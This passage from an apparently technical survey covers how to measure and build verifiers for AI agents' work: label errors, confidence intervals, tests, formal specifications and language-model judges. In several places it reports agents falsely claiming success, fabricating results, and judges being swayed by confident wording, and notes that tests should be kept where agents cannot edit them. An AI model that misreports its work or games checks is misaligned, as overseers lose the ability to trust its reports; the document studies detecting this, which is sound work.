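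A better test would show some annotators an equally well-argued case for the opposite verdict and count how many change their minds. Alternatively, a third person could look at the evidence the verifier cited without knowing its verdict. Until one of these tests is done, 0.39 is the safer estimate of how well the verifier matches independent human judgement on these runs, and the second stage is best treated as a way to find labels to recheck. Labels revised this way also can't be used to rank competing verifiers fairly, because the annotators saw only one verifier's arguments.

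### What wrong labels do to the false positive rate

Rosset and colleagues also had their own expert rejudge 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's experts had labelled successful. The expert considered 8 of them (27%) failures. In one, the task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent opened one with a phone screenshot. With only 30 runs, the 95% interval for the failure rate is 14% to 44%. The expert also applied Rosset and colleagues' own guidelines, so some of the 8 may reflect a different definition of success.

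The false positive rate is calculated only from runs labelled as failures, so it omits any failure mislabelled as a success. If labellers tend to miss the subtle failures, the measured rate will be too low. Suppose 100 runs failed, but labellers passed the 20 subtlest. A verifier accepts 4 of the 80 obvious failures and 16 of the 20 subtle ones. Its actual false positive rate is 20%, but the measured rate is 4/80, or 5%. A better verifier that rejected the subtle failures would have up to 20 correct rejections counted as false negatives.

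The opposite mistake makes the false positive rate too high. Let m be the share of labelled failures that are actually correct. If the verifier treats them like any other correct runs, then

measured false positive rate = (1 − m)a + m(1 − b)

Dong and colleagues found that the benchmarks' checkers had wrongly rejected the agent's work in 10.7% of the 150 failures. Another 4.7% came from broken tasks, such as reading the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. If 10.7% of failure labels are wrong, a verifier that accepts 1% of wrong runs and rejects 10% of correct ones would have a measured false positive rate of 10.5%, and a perfect verifier would have a slightly worse one, 10.7%.

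This has already distorted published results. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the *VeriCUA* verifier accepted 28 runs that the official checker had marked as failures, a false positive rate of 13.9%. According to *VeriCUA*, the checker was wrong about roughly 18 of them. Relabelling those would lower the rate to about 5.5%.

Such corrections can make the verifier look more accurate than it is, though, if people check only the runs where it disagrees with the label. In a wider audit of 814 recorded runs, *VeriCUA*'s verdict contradicted the label on 81, and a model from a different family, which saw neither verdict, agreed with *VeriCUA* on 51 of them. The audit did not recheck the other 733 runs, including any on which the verifier and the label were both wrong. It should have rechecked a random sample of those.

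Label errors also cluster on hard tasks. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined the tests that decide whether a coding agent's patch is correct. Language models judged that the tests rejected valid patches on 74% of the tasks the agent never solved, but on only 20% of those it sometimes solved. Human labels showed a similar gap, 61% against 21%. Extra labellers are therefore most useful on the hard tasks. The tests also passed incorrect patches at every level of difficulty, and at least 26% of the passing patches were wrong.

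### Planted errors and natural ones

Another way to get known failures is to plant them, as Lijo did by changing one figure in a financial brief. The label is then certain if the original work was correct, and the researcher can make as many errors of any kind as the study needs. With two hundred rebookings that each have a wrong date, a researcher can measure how often a verifier misses wrong dates, but not how often agents get dates wrong or whether the verifier catches agents' real mistakes.

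Natural failures can look quite different from planted ones. In Sun and colleagues' set, annotators found a reasoning or planning error in 86% of the failed runs, and many of the hardest failures to spot were runs in which the agent wrongly claimed success. The agent's whole account then supports the wrong result. If a researcher changes a date in a finished report, the rest of the trajectory contradicts it, which may make the error easier to find. Changing a tool's reply halfway through a run and letting the agent continue is more realistic, but someone has to check that the agent didn't recover.

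Natural errors are the only direct evidence of how a verifier will perform in use, but a good agent makes few of them. If it fails 5% of the time, collecting 150 failures takes about 3,000 runs. A sensible compromise is to estimate the verifier's overall error rates on natural runs and use planted errors to study its particular weaknesses. Planted errors can also be mixed into the labellers' queue to measure how many failures the labellers miss.

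### How many runs are enough

Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, a project that generates training data for desktop agents, had people judge 100 runs without seeing the verifier's verdict. The verifier agreed with them on 87. The 95% interval is 79.0% to 92.2%, so a rival that scored 82% or 91% on a similar sample would not be clearly worse or better. The Wilson formula gives this interval for a share x measured on n cases, with z = 1.96:

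[x + z²/2n ± z√(x(1 − x)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many runs.

A verifier that accepts none of 150 wrong outputs could still have a false positive rate of about 2%, because a verifier with that rate has a 5% chance of accepting none (0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The upper limit is about 3/n, the same rule of three as for auditing an agent's drafts, but here n counts only the wrong outputs. If the agent is right 80% of the time, finding 150 wrong outputs means labelling about 750 runs, which would cost around $8,000 at Careerflow's prices.

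How precisely to measure a verifier's false positive rate depends on the decision the measurement informs. In the costed example, the verifier was no longer worth using once that rate reached about 12%. If it accepts 2 of 40 wrong runs, the confidence interval is 1.4% to 16.5%, which is too wide to settle whether to use it. If it accepts 5 of 100, the measured rate is the same, but the interval is 2.2% to 11.2%, just below the threshold. Small samples also make published figures uncertain. The Universal Verifier's 1% false positive rate on the 140-run set rests on about 60 failures, and accepting one failure in 60 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 9%.

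These formulas assume the runs are independent. But attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so 150 failures on 30 tasks provide less information than 150 failures on 150 tasks. Resampling whole tasks instead of single runs gives an interval that better accounts for this correlation.

### Splitting the data and reporting by difficulty

All runs of a task should go in either the development data or the test data. Otherwise a verifier can learn the answer to a task during development and recognise it in the test. Related tasks should also stay together. For example, Wei and colleagues branch several new tasks off one recorded run, so those tasks share their opening steps.

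The test runs should also be separate from the runs used to develop the verifier. Rosset and colleagues used the 140-run set while developing the Universal Verifier, and its false positive rate was higher on the external set, at 8%. The tasks and annotators differed too, so tuning may not explain the whole gap, but the external figure is the better guide to how the verifier will perform on new runs.

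A verifier can score well overall and still do poorly on hard cases. Sun and colleagues built a hard subset of 284 runs, mostly ones their annotators had disagreed on. The most accurate model judge scored 89.7% on the full set and 69.7% on the hard one. About 70% of the hard runs were failures, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored about the same. Both error rates should therefore be reported for each level of difficulty. Difficulty can be defined by annotator disagreement, the agent's success rate over repeated attempts, or the length of the run, but it should not depend on the verifier's own mistakes.

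If false positive rates are reported separately for easy and hard failures, readers can estimate the overall rate for their own agents. Suppose a verifier accepts 2% of easy failures and 30% of hard ones. If 10% of an agent's failures are hard, the overall false positive rate is 4.8%. If a better agent makes fewer easy mistakes, so that 60% of its failures are hard, the rate rises to 18.8% with the same verifier.

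## Checking results with tests, state checks and proofs

Programs take the least compute to run of any verifier, so it makes sense to try them first on a set of labelled runs. They give wrong results when the programmer forgets a requirement or adds one the task never had.

### Five kinds of check

Suppose an agent has written a function that moves an airline booking to a new date. A unit test runs the function on one chosen input and compares the result with a known answer. For booking 123 and 7 March, for example, the stored date should become 7 March and the fee should be $50. Such a test is fast and exact, but it covers only the inputs its author thought of. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the web framework Django had to pass a database password through a setting that accepts only text. The existing tests tried only text passwords, so they passed 25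 patches that would fail on a numeric one. Tests can also stop too early. In a case from *Probe to Generate* (2026), the tests checked the function that escapes special characters in a web page but never ran the later code that turns web addresses into links, which the fix also had to get right.

A property-based test states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool such as Hypothesis generates many inputs to look for one that breaks it. For the booking function, one rule might be that moving a booking to another date and back restores the original date. The tester no longer has to work out the right answer for each input. But a function that does nothing also satisfies this rule, so choosing the rules takes as much thought as working out the answers did.

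Agents can write such tests themselves. On *PBT-Bench* (2026), a set of 100 problems from 40 Python libraries, the best agent's tests exposed 83% of the planted bugs. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026), agents' searches of real software led to 136 non-duplicate bug reports. Maintainers confirmed 65 as new bugs and had rejected or not yet answered the rest.

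If people already trust an older version of a program, a tester can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and look for differences. This suits a rewrite that should leave behaviour unchanged, such as moving the fare calculation to a faster language. When the task is to change behaviour, someone has to decide which differences are errors, and that can be hard. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study called PatchDiff, which took 877 patches that had passed their benchmark's tests and compared them with the developers' own fixes. On generated inputs, 260 patches behaved differently from the fixes. The researchers inspected 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They could not decide about the other 51 because nobody had written down what the program should do in those cases.

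A state check reads the database or file system after the agent's run. If the task was to change the date of booking 123, the simplest check looks up the booking and compares the date, but it would pass an agent that also cancelled the return flight. A better check copies the database before the run, compares everything afterwards, and allows only the changes on a short list, such as the new date and the $50 charge. This catches damage to the database that nobody predicted, but it would miss an email sent to the wrong customer. Whoever writes the check also has to exempt harmless changes, such as new log entries.

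Finally, a program can compare the claims in an agent's report with what the agent's tools returned. This check would catch the agent that announced a 5 pm departure when the tool had returned 23:00. It might also reject a correct sum of two fares because no tool returned the total, and it might accept a report that gives the right time for the wrong flight.

Any of these checks can also fail to run properly and still report success. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a release gate that gave a pass based on checks it had never run. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, Wu and colleagues report that fixing the code that reads the test logs changed the verdict on 79 patches. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, therefore recommends asking separately whether the verifier ran on this exact version of the work and whether its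 verdicts are reliable. The tests should also be stored where the agent cannot edit them.

### How often passing code is still wrong

SWE-bench Verified takes its hidden tests from the developers' original fixes. Those tests show that one particular fix works, but may not separate right patches from wrong ones in general. PatchDiff, which also ran all of each project's own tests, and three other groups have re-examined patches that passed.

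To strengthen the tests, Yu and colleagues first found lines that each fix affected but no test ran, and had a model write tests for them. Then they had a model write mutants, plausible but wrong versions of the fix that passed every existing test, and added tests to reject those. They ran the new tests on patches from the 30 leading agents. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), Ma, Mikek and colleagues took patches by Claude Opus 4.8 and had another model search for any input on which a patch behaved differently from the developers' fix. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them.

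| Study | Further check on patches that passed | Share that failed it |
|---|---|---|
| PatchDiff, in Wu and colleagues | All of the project's own tests | 8% |
| Yu and colleagues | Strengthened tests | 20% |
| Ma and colleagues | Search for any difference from the developers' fix | 32% |
| METR | Maintainer's decision to merge | About half |

The strengthened tests cut the leading agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2% and moved it from first place to fifth. The 20% figure depends on those tests being fair. Before the main evaluation, the researchers had to revise or remove new tests on 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests required details of the developers' own fix. The 32% figure is probably too high as an estimate of wrong patches, since PatchDiff's inspectors often could not confirm that a difference was an error.

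METR's figure measures more than correctness. Maintainers rejected some patches because they did not solve the problem or broke other code, but others only for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards. They also accepted only 68% of the human fixes that the projects had already merged, though METR adjusted its figure of about half for this. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now old, and the agents could not respond to comments as a human contributor would. The study still matters to anyone estimating how much work a check involves, because a patch that works but needs rewriting takes up maintainer time that a test suite does not measure.

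### Tests that reject correct work

Tests that are too strict can reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. One task's tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name crashed. Another task described one bug in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.

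METR's maintainers, by contrast, looked at rejected patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had failed a valid patch. Both results can be right, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model kept failing, and bad tests are one reason a model might keep failing.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests required unstated details, while others accepted incomplete fixes.

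According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company Datacurve found that SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong patches and rejected 24% of correct ones, while the tests in its own benchmark, DeepSWE, accepted 0.3% of wrong patches and rejected 1.1% of correct ones. At these rates, passing SWE-Bench Pro's tests multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by about 9, and passing DeepSWE's multiplies them by about 330. A language model judged which patches were correct, and Datacurve has an interest in the result, so an independent replication with human labels would be useful. If the true gap is at least a tenth as large, careful test writing improves verification more than most methods in this field.

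Live work rarely comes with hidden tests, so agents write their own. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well those tests judge patches. They collected 82,579 patches for 619 tasks, labelled each with the official tests, and ran each agent's tests for a task on all of that task's patches. Tests by GPT-5.6-sol rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Tests by Claude Opus 4.8 were more balanced, at 74.1% and 76.5%. If every wrong patch that the tests failed to reject counts as accepted, acceptance by GPT-5.6-sol's tests multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by 4.4, compared with 3.0 for Opus 4.8's. GPT-5.6-sol's tests are therefore the better filter by this measure, but using them means losing about half of the correct patches.

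GPT-5.6-sol's tests reproduced the original bug and judged every patch correctly on 9.2% of tasks. This figure makes the tests look worse than they were, because each task had about 130 patches and one misjudged patch was enough to fail. Some of the misjudgments are also matters of opinion. For the Caddy web server, one agent's test ignored the order of a list of addresses and required an error for an empty setting. The official tests checked the order but did not require the error, and the task description mentioned neither.

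An agent's own tests also become slightly weaker evidence once it has used them to revise its work. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues review, 21.8% of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed generated tests failed the hidden ones. After the model revised its patches against the generated tests, that share rose to 25.5%, although more patches were correct overall.

### Proofs, and what they prove

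Testing checks a program on some inputs, while formal verification covers all of them. Someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of what a correct result must satisfy. A person, a model or an automatic solver then proves that the program meets it, and a tool such as Lean or Dafny checks the proof. Clark Barrett, who co-created a widely used solver, said in Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* that the main difference is knowing when you are done. Testing can find many problems without showing that none remain.

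The hard part is then writing a correct specification. A specification for a function that returns the largest number in a list might require only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list. A function that returns a number that is far too large would satisfy this, so the specification must also require the result to be in the list. Models make this kind of mistake. One generated specification in *VerusEval* (2026) required the returned list to have the minimum length, but not to belong to the set it should have come from.

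A specification can even be missing altogether. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an existing system in which a model writes programs in Dafny for later translation into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of simple programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 attempts, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, the clause that states what the result must satisfy. For those programs, Dafny had proved properties such as that the code would finish running, but nothing general about whether the answer was right. The likely cause is that the example in the system's prompt had no postcondition either, only some expected outputs, which Dafny assumes during the proof.

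Only 1.9% of accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the separate specification. This figure is easy to misread because, as Vempaty and colleagues point out, it excludes sensible postconditions written directly into the program but counts references to definitions that are always true. The 94.7% figure is more solid. The programs were mostly fine, since 92.6% of all attempts passed HumanEval's basic tests, but the label "verified" added little evidence of that.

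Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own system, which requires such a reference. Among programs with every part verified, 11.5% still failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. Faulty translation or faulty tests could explain some of these failures, but weak specifications are an obvious possible cause. On the second benchmark, they also turned each postcondition into a small program and ran it on right and wrong answers. Of 1,316 verified programs that had passed the hidden tests, only 41% also passed this check and the related ones. Only 22% of attempts on that benchmark produced a fully verified program, so a user who accepted only those programs would have to discard or review most of the work.

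A specification can also have assumptions that contradict each other, in which case any conclusion follows from them. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports a mathematical statement in Lean that a reviewer model had judged faithful to the original, although its assumptions could not all be true. A quick way to expose many such cases is to replace the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and check whether the proof still succeeds.

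Ma and colleagues measured how much a good specification helps. They built specifications, proofs and verified fixes for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Working alone, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85.0% of the tasks. When it also had to write its own specification and verify its code against it, it solved between 83.8% and 85.6%, depending on the proof system, so the extra work didn't help. When given a correct specification, it solved 94.0% to 96.2%. Part of that gain came from learning which functions to change, but about 7 percentage points remained when the comparison runs also had that information.

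The model that wrote the supplied specifications had seen the correct fix and the hidden tests, an advantage no user could reproduce. The 95% is therefore a ceiling for what better specifications could achieve on these tasks. The model's own specifications passed an audit by other models only 56% of the time. They usually described each function correctly, but 42.5% of them left out some of the behaviour that the issue required. A student who wants to improve formal verification for agents should probably work on these omissions before proofs.

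### FormalJudge: turning a request into constraints

Formal checks can apply to an agent's actions as well as to code it wrote. *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate the user's request into constraints that a solver can check. In one example, the user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and, if they fly, a hotel booking that starts on the day they arrive. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March, which fits the budget but breaks the date condition.

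FormalJudge works in four steps:

1. A model breaks the request into small factual questions, such as the total cost and the arrival date.
2. A program reads as many answers as it can directly from the tools' replies, and a model answers the rest from the relevant part of the trajectory.
3. A model writes the constraints in Dafny: total cost ≤ budget, and if there is a flight, check-in date ≥ arrival date.
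4. A solver evaluates them. Since 750 ≤ 800 the budget holds, but 15 March is before 16 March, so the run fails.

The verdict is right, but the second constraint is wrong. The user wanted the hotel booking to start on the arrival day, but a booking from 17 March would satisfy the formula and leave the user without a room for a night. The solver cannot detect this error because the request is not part of its input.

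Zhou and colleagues compared the method with simpler uses of the same judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, on runs by seven agents. These are the average accuracies:

| Benchmark | Model gives a verdict | Model writes a Python check | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (unsafe actions) | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| VitaBench (users' constraints) | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Deceivers (fabricated results) | 65% | 75% | 94% |

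The gain is largest for fabricated results, which makes sense because FormalJudge takes its facts from the agent's actions and the tools' replies and ignores the agent's explanations. A judge with 7 billion parameters was more than 90% accurate at detecting deception by a model ten times its size.

Zhou and colleagues credit the formal proofs for the advantage over Python, but this seems doubtful because Python can compare 750 with 800 as reliably as a solver can once the facts are fixed numbers and dates. The small questions and the direct reading of tool replies may explain most of the difference, and giving the Python version the same extracted facts would settle the question. The labels are also weak because they came from a vote of three models, including the judge itself, rather than from people. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to breaking up the request and extracting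 the facts, the steps that still depend on a model.

### Evidence files

Some requirements are hard to state formally. *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (Matsakis, 2026) gives the example of a warning that must appear prominently on every relevant form. No formula defines "prominently", but an agent can make a reasonable judgement. Matsakis has the agent record that judgement in an evidence file, with its reasoning and a list of the inputs it relied on, such as particular functions and tests.

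Every time the code changes, an automatic check confirms that each requirement has an evidence file and that the listed inputs still match the code. If someone edits the function that displays the warning, the check fails until an agent has looked at the requirement again. The check uses few resources. Nothing automatic checks the reasoning, so if an agent misread the form, its file still passes. Matsakis expects other agents to reread the files from time to time and find mistakes that the first one missed, which is what he means by a ratchet.

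He offers the method as an experiment and gives no error rates. The most useful measurement would be how often an agent misses a relevant input. For example, if the warning's colour comes from a style sheet that the file does not list, someone can turn the text white on white and the check will still pass. A student could plant such changes in a project and count how many cause a check to fail. The same experiment would show how often harmless edits force a review, which determines whether the method saves money.

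### Making good specifications cheaply, and knowing that they are good

Writing checks by hand for every task takes the effort that automatic checking is meant to save, and checks written by models have gaps. Progress therefore depends on measuring how accurate the checks are, which requires examples of both correct and incorrect work. Ma and colleagues do this for specifications. A specification must reject the original buggy program and most versions of the correct program with one small change. Other models then try to build a wrong program that passes, and look for inputs on which the specification contradicts the correct program's behaviour. For tests, Lu, Wang and colleagues' collection of patches can be used to measure directly how often tests accept incorrect patches and reject correct ones.

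Mutants are much easier to obtain than real failures, but their errors are planted. A test suite that catches every changed operator may still miss forgotten requirements, which Ma and colleagues found to be the usual problem. Correct alternative solutions are harder to find than wrong ones, and without them a researcher cannot tell whether a test is strict or unfairly rejects correct work.

Checks for ordinary agent tasks often go without even the most basic testing. Engineers who verify hardware and control software have had automatic ways to find empty specifications since 2001. *ESBMC-PLC* (2026) applied one to a suite of industrial control programs and found that 2 of 207 properties were empty. *Bounded Loops* (2026) observes that nothing equivalent exists for the commands and test suites used to decide whether an agent has finished. A rough version is easy to build. It would run each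 check on the state before the agent started, on an empty output, and on another task's output, and discard the check if it passes any of them when it should not. In the rebooking example, this would discard a check that passes while the flight is still on 5 March.

Most of the evidence so far comes from code, where a developer's existing fix can serve as a reference for the correct result. Bookings, spreadsheets and reports usually have no such reference. A thesis could take a hundred requests for these tasks, have a model turn each into a state check, and collect correct and incorrect runs to measure how often the checks reject correct results and accept incorrect ones. It should also record how many minutes a person needs to read and correct each check, because if a check takes ten minutes to repair and runs only once, looking at the result may be faster.

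## Using language models to judge finished runs

Tests and state checks require someone to specify the correct result for each task. A language-model judge needs only the request and the record of the run, so it can check work that has no test. Judges range from a single model call to a group of agents that takes tens of minutes to assess one run.

### One call to one model

The simplest judge is a language model that is given the task and the run and asked whether the agent succeeded. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had graduate students label 931 runs by four phone agents, then compared six judges on five models. Their own simple judge gives the model a list of the agent's actions and up to 48 small screenshots spread evenly over the run. With Gemini 3 Flash, it matched the human label on 90.9% of runs. With GPT-5-mini, it scored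 90.8% and used about 3,500 tokens a run, while the best of the more elaborate judges scored 90.6% and used 21,900.

The number of screenshots mattered most. Showing the judge only the final screen lowered the judge's score by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding a text description of every button and field on the screen made almost no difference.

Such judges have a serious fault: they tend to accept an agent's claim of success. Advani used five models, each with five different prompts, to judge whether the agent had completed the task in about 300 customer-service runs. Performance was measured by AUROC, here the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No combination of model and prompt exceeded 0.65, even when the prompt included the benchmark's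 full task specification. Runs with confident phrases such as "successfully" got completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher, whether or not the agent had done the work.

Advani's word-pattern classifiers scored 0.83 on tasks they had not seen. However, they had been trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark, and the judges had not. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also now old. Advani reports that judges scored only 0.54 on a second benchmark, AppWorld, but this does not show that they judged badly. The agent had failed in all 200 of those runs, which differed only in whether it reported that it had failed. A perfect judge of completion would reject all 200 with equal confidence and score 0.5.

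*BabelJudge* (2026) lists further faults in judges that compare two runs. They can prefer a run because of its position in the prompt or because it is longer, and they can fail to notice that an agent called a tool that doesn't exist or passed a wrong value to a real one. For example, a judge could miss a rebooking call that gave 8 March instead of 7 March.

A judge's faults also depend on the model it is built on. Wang and colleagues found that, on the runs nearly all their judges got wrong, judges built on one model mostly rejected good runs, while those built on another mostly accepted bad ones. Anyone who changes the model behind a judge therefore has to measure both error rates again.

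### The Universal Verifier, step by step

One task on which Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft ran the Universal Verifier asks what a window seat costs on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi and back on given dates, or whether there are no such flights. The verifier works as follows:

1. A model writes a rubric from the request alone, before it sees the run. Here the agent can earn 2 points for searching correctly, 7 for establishing whether direct flights exist, and 4 for reporting the seat price. The last criterion counts only if there are flights.
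2. A model scores the rubric provisionally from the agent's actions, without any screenshots.
3. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion. This takes one call per screenshot, and a small model can do it.
4. For each criterion, a model examines the few most relevant screenshots and writes down what they show.
5. A model settles which conditional criteria apply, corrects any assumptions in the rubric that turned out to be wrong, and rescores the run. If a screenshot contradicts the agent, the screenshot wins.
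6. A separate pass looks for side effects that the user did not ask for, and takes off points for them.
7. A model decides whether the user got what they wanted, which gives the outcome verdict. A further step classifies each mistake and finds where it happened.

For the run with 47 screenshots mentioned earlier, 47 of the 65 calls were for rating screenshots, so the cost grows with the length of the run. Many of the calls can run in parallel, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the cost.

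When an early version wrote and scored the rubric in one call, it tended to write criteria that the agent had already met. Early rubrics also included requirements that the user had never stated. For example, one task was to find a live music event in Nashville and then songs by its performers on Spotify. The old rubric took off points for missing ticket prices and links, so a good run scored 5 out of 9 and failed. The new rubric left out those requirements, and the same run scored 5 out of 6 and passed. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics produced about half of the improvement in kappa.

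Scoring the run with and without screenshots helps catch invented facts. One agent reported that an image-captioning model improved a standard quality score by 6.2%, but the page it visited gave 2.8%. A judge given only the agent's report would have seen no sign of the error.

### Does the design matter more than the model?

Rosset and colleagues compared their Universal Verifier with two older verifiers. The WebVoyager judge receives the agent's final answer and up to 30 screenshots in one call. WebJudge extracts the key points of the task, picks out the most relevant screenshots, and gives them to a model along with the full list of actions. Both originally used older models, so the researchers also ran them on GPT-5.2, the model the Universal Verifier uses. In each cell of this table, the first figure is for the 140 internal runs and the second is for the 106 external ones.

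| Verifier and model | Kappa | Wrong runs accepted | Correct runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 / 0.13 | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 / 0.36 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 / 0.26 | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-4o | 0.53 / – | 36% / – | 12% / – |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

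The external figures favour the Universal Verifier because they use labels that annotators gave after seeing its verdicts. Against the annotators' earlier labels, its kappa was 0.39 and it rejected 62% of the correct runs. The internal runs give a fairer comparison, although Rosset and colleagues tuned their verifier on those runs and did not tune the other two verifiers.

They conclude that the advantage comes from the design, not the model. This is right for kappa, since replacing the WebVoyager judge with the Universal Verifier raises kappa by about 0.2 with either model, while replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 raises it by about 0.1 in either design.

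The near-zero false positive rate, however, is mostly due to the newer model, GPT-5.2. On the internal runs, the newer model cut the false positive rate by 35 points in both designs, while the better design cut it by 9 points with both models. The newer model also raised the share of correct runs that were rejected by 20 points in both designs, while the better design lowered it by 12 points with both models. So the newer model mainly made the verifier stricter, while the better design reduced both kinds of error.

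In the earlier cost example, each point of the false positive rate cost $450 per 1,000 runs and each point of the false negative rate cost $70. At those prices, the newer model would save about $14,000 per 1,000 runs and the better design about $5,000. Choosing a model by kappa can lead to the wrong choice. In a separate test of the Universal Verifier with different models, GPT-5 had a higher kappa than GPT-5.2 (0.72 against 0.68), but it accepted 5% of the wrong runs while GPT-5.2 accepted none. GPT-5.2's rejection rate for correct runs was 7 points higher, which would cost about $500 per 1,000 runs, but GPT-5's extra false positives would cost about $2,300.

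Wang and colleagues found even less benefit from elaborate designs. When they excluded two weak methods, the choice of model explained 49% of the variation in accuracy and the choice of method 11%. With those two included, the model explained 21% and the method 49%. On their phone runs, WebJudge scored 3.1 points below their simple judge and used 20 times as many tokens.

They did not test the Universal Verifier, and phone tasks may contain fewer of the subtle false claims it is good at catching. An obvious experiment is to run the 48-screenshot judge on Rosset and colleagues' 140 runs with a current model. This would cost very little. If the simple judge did nearly as well as the Universal Verifier, most of the 65 calls would be hard to justify.

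Rosset and colleagues also used their verifier to rescore several benchmarks. On WebVoyager, the original judge passed 90.6% of the runs by a GPT-5 agent, and the Universal Verifier passed 71.0%. This is weak evidence that the benchmark's scores are inflated, because a verifier that rejects 32% of correct runs would pass only 68% of an agent's runs even if the agent never failed.

### Letting an agent design the verifier

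The Universal Verifier's prompts run to about 2,000 lines. To test whether an agent could write them, Rosset and colleagues deleted the prompts, kept the code, and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write new prompts using a list of design principles. After each change, the agent measured kappa on the 140 runs, and the system undid any change that raised the false positive rate. A second agent checked that the first was not copying test cases into the prompts.

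It reached a kappa of about 0.55 in about a day, compared with about 0.7 for the expert after three weeks. It mostly adjusted thresholds and reworded rules to fix individual failures. The expert drew more general lessons, such as that the verifier should separate trivial faults from critical ones, and those produced the large gains.

When the agent started from the expert's finished prompts, it improved on them. Its most useful change was to give the outcome step the rubric score. The verifier could then fail a run that scored 95% or more only if it identified a specific critical problem. Some of the improvement may be luck, because identical prompts gave kappas from 0.64 to 0.71. The agent also used the same 140 runs for all its choices, so the improved prompts need testing on new runs.

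Starting with an agent looks sensible for a thesis. It could produce a usable first verifier in a day, and the student could spend the remaining time reading its mistakes, which is how the expert got their best ideas.

### Ranking several attempts

A judge that scores runs from 1 to 5 often gives two different runs the same score. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces such ties by using the probability the language model assigns to each possible score before writing one. An ordinary judge keeps only the most likely score. If the model gives run A a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and run B a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, an ordinary judge scores both runs 5. Their expected scores are 4.6 and 4.9, so run B ranks higher.

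The full method uses 20 score levels, asks about C separate criteria, and repeats each question K times. The score of a run τ on task x is the average

R(x, τ) = (1 ÷ CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, τ) φ(v_g)

where p is the probability the model gives to score level v_g under criterion c, and φ turns that level into a number. For coding tasks the three criteria are whether the run meets the specification, whether the output has the right format, and whether the logs are free of errors.

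Kwok and colleagues tested each part of the method on pairs of runs from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where one run had passed and the other had failed, and found modest gains. The method ranked the passing run higher 73.1% of the time with the coarsest scale and 77.5% with 20 levels. Raising the repeats from 1 to 16 improved accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. Using a single criterion gave 75.2% to 76.4%, and using all three gave 78.3%.

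In their best example, two agents sped up a slow database query, but only one properly checked that its output was unchanged. An ordinary judge compared the two runs 100 times, preferring the run with the proper check 12 times and tying 88 times. The 20-level expected score produced no ties, but it favored that run 77 times and the other 23 times. Breaking the ordinary judge's ties by coin toss would have picked the right run about 56 times, so the real gain is from about 56 to 77.

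Comparing every pair of runs soon becomes expensive, and Kwok and colleagues use a tournament to limit the number. They arrange N runs in a random circle and compare each with its neighbour. Every run then appears once in the first position and once in the second, so a preference for either position cancels out on average. The k runs that do best become pivots. Each remaining run is compared with every pivot, and the pivots are compared with each other. The number of comparisons is

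N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2

For 20 runs and 3 pivots, this gives 20 + 51 + 3 = 74 comparisons, against 190 for all pairs. The actual number is 68 to 70, because the algorithm skips pairs it already compared in the circle. But each comparison uses 8 repeats and 3 criteria by default, or 24 model calls, so 74 comparisons take 1,776 calls. In each call, the model reads two whole runs.

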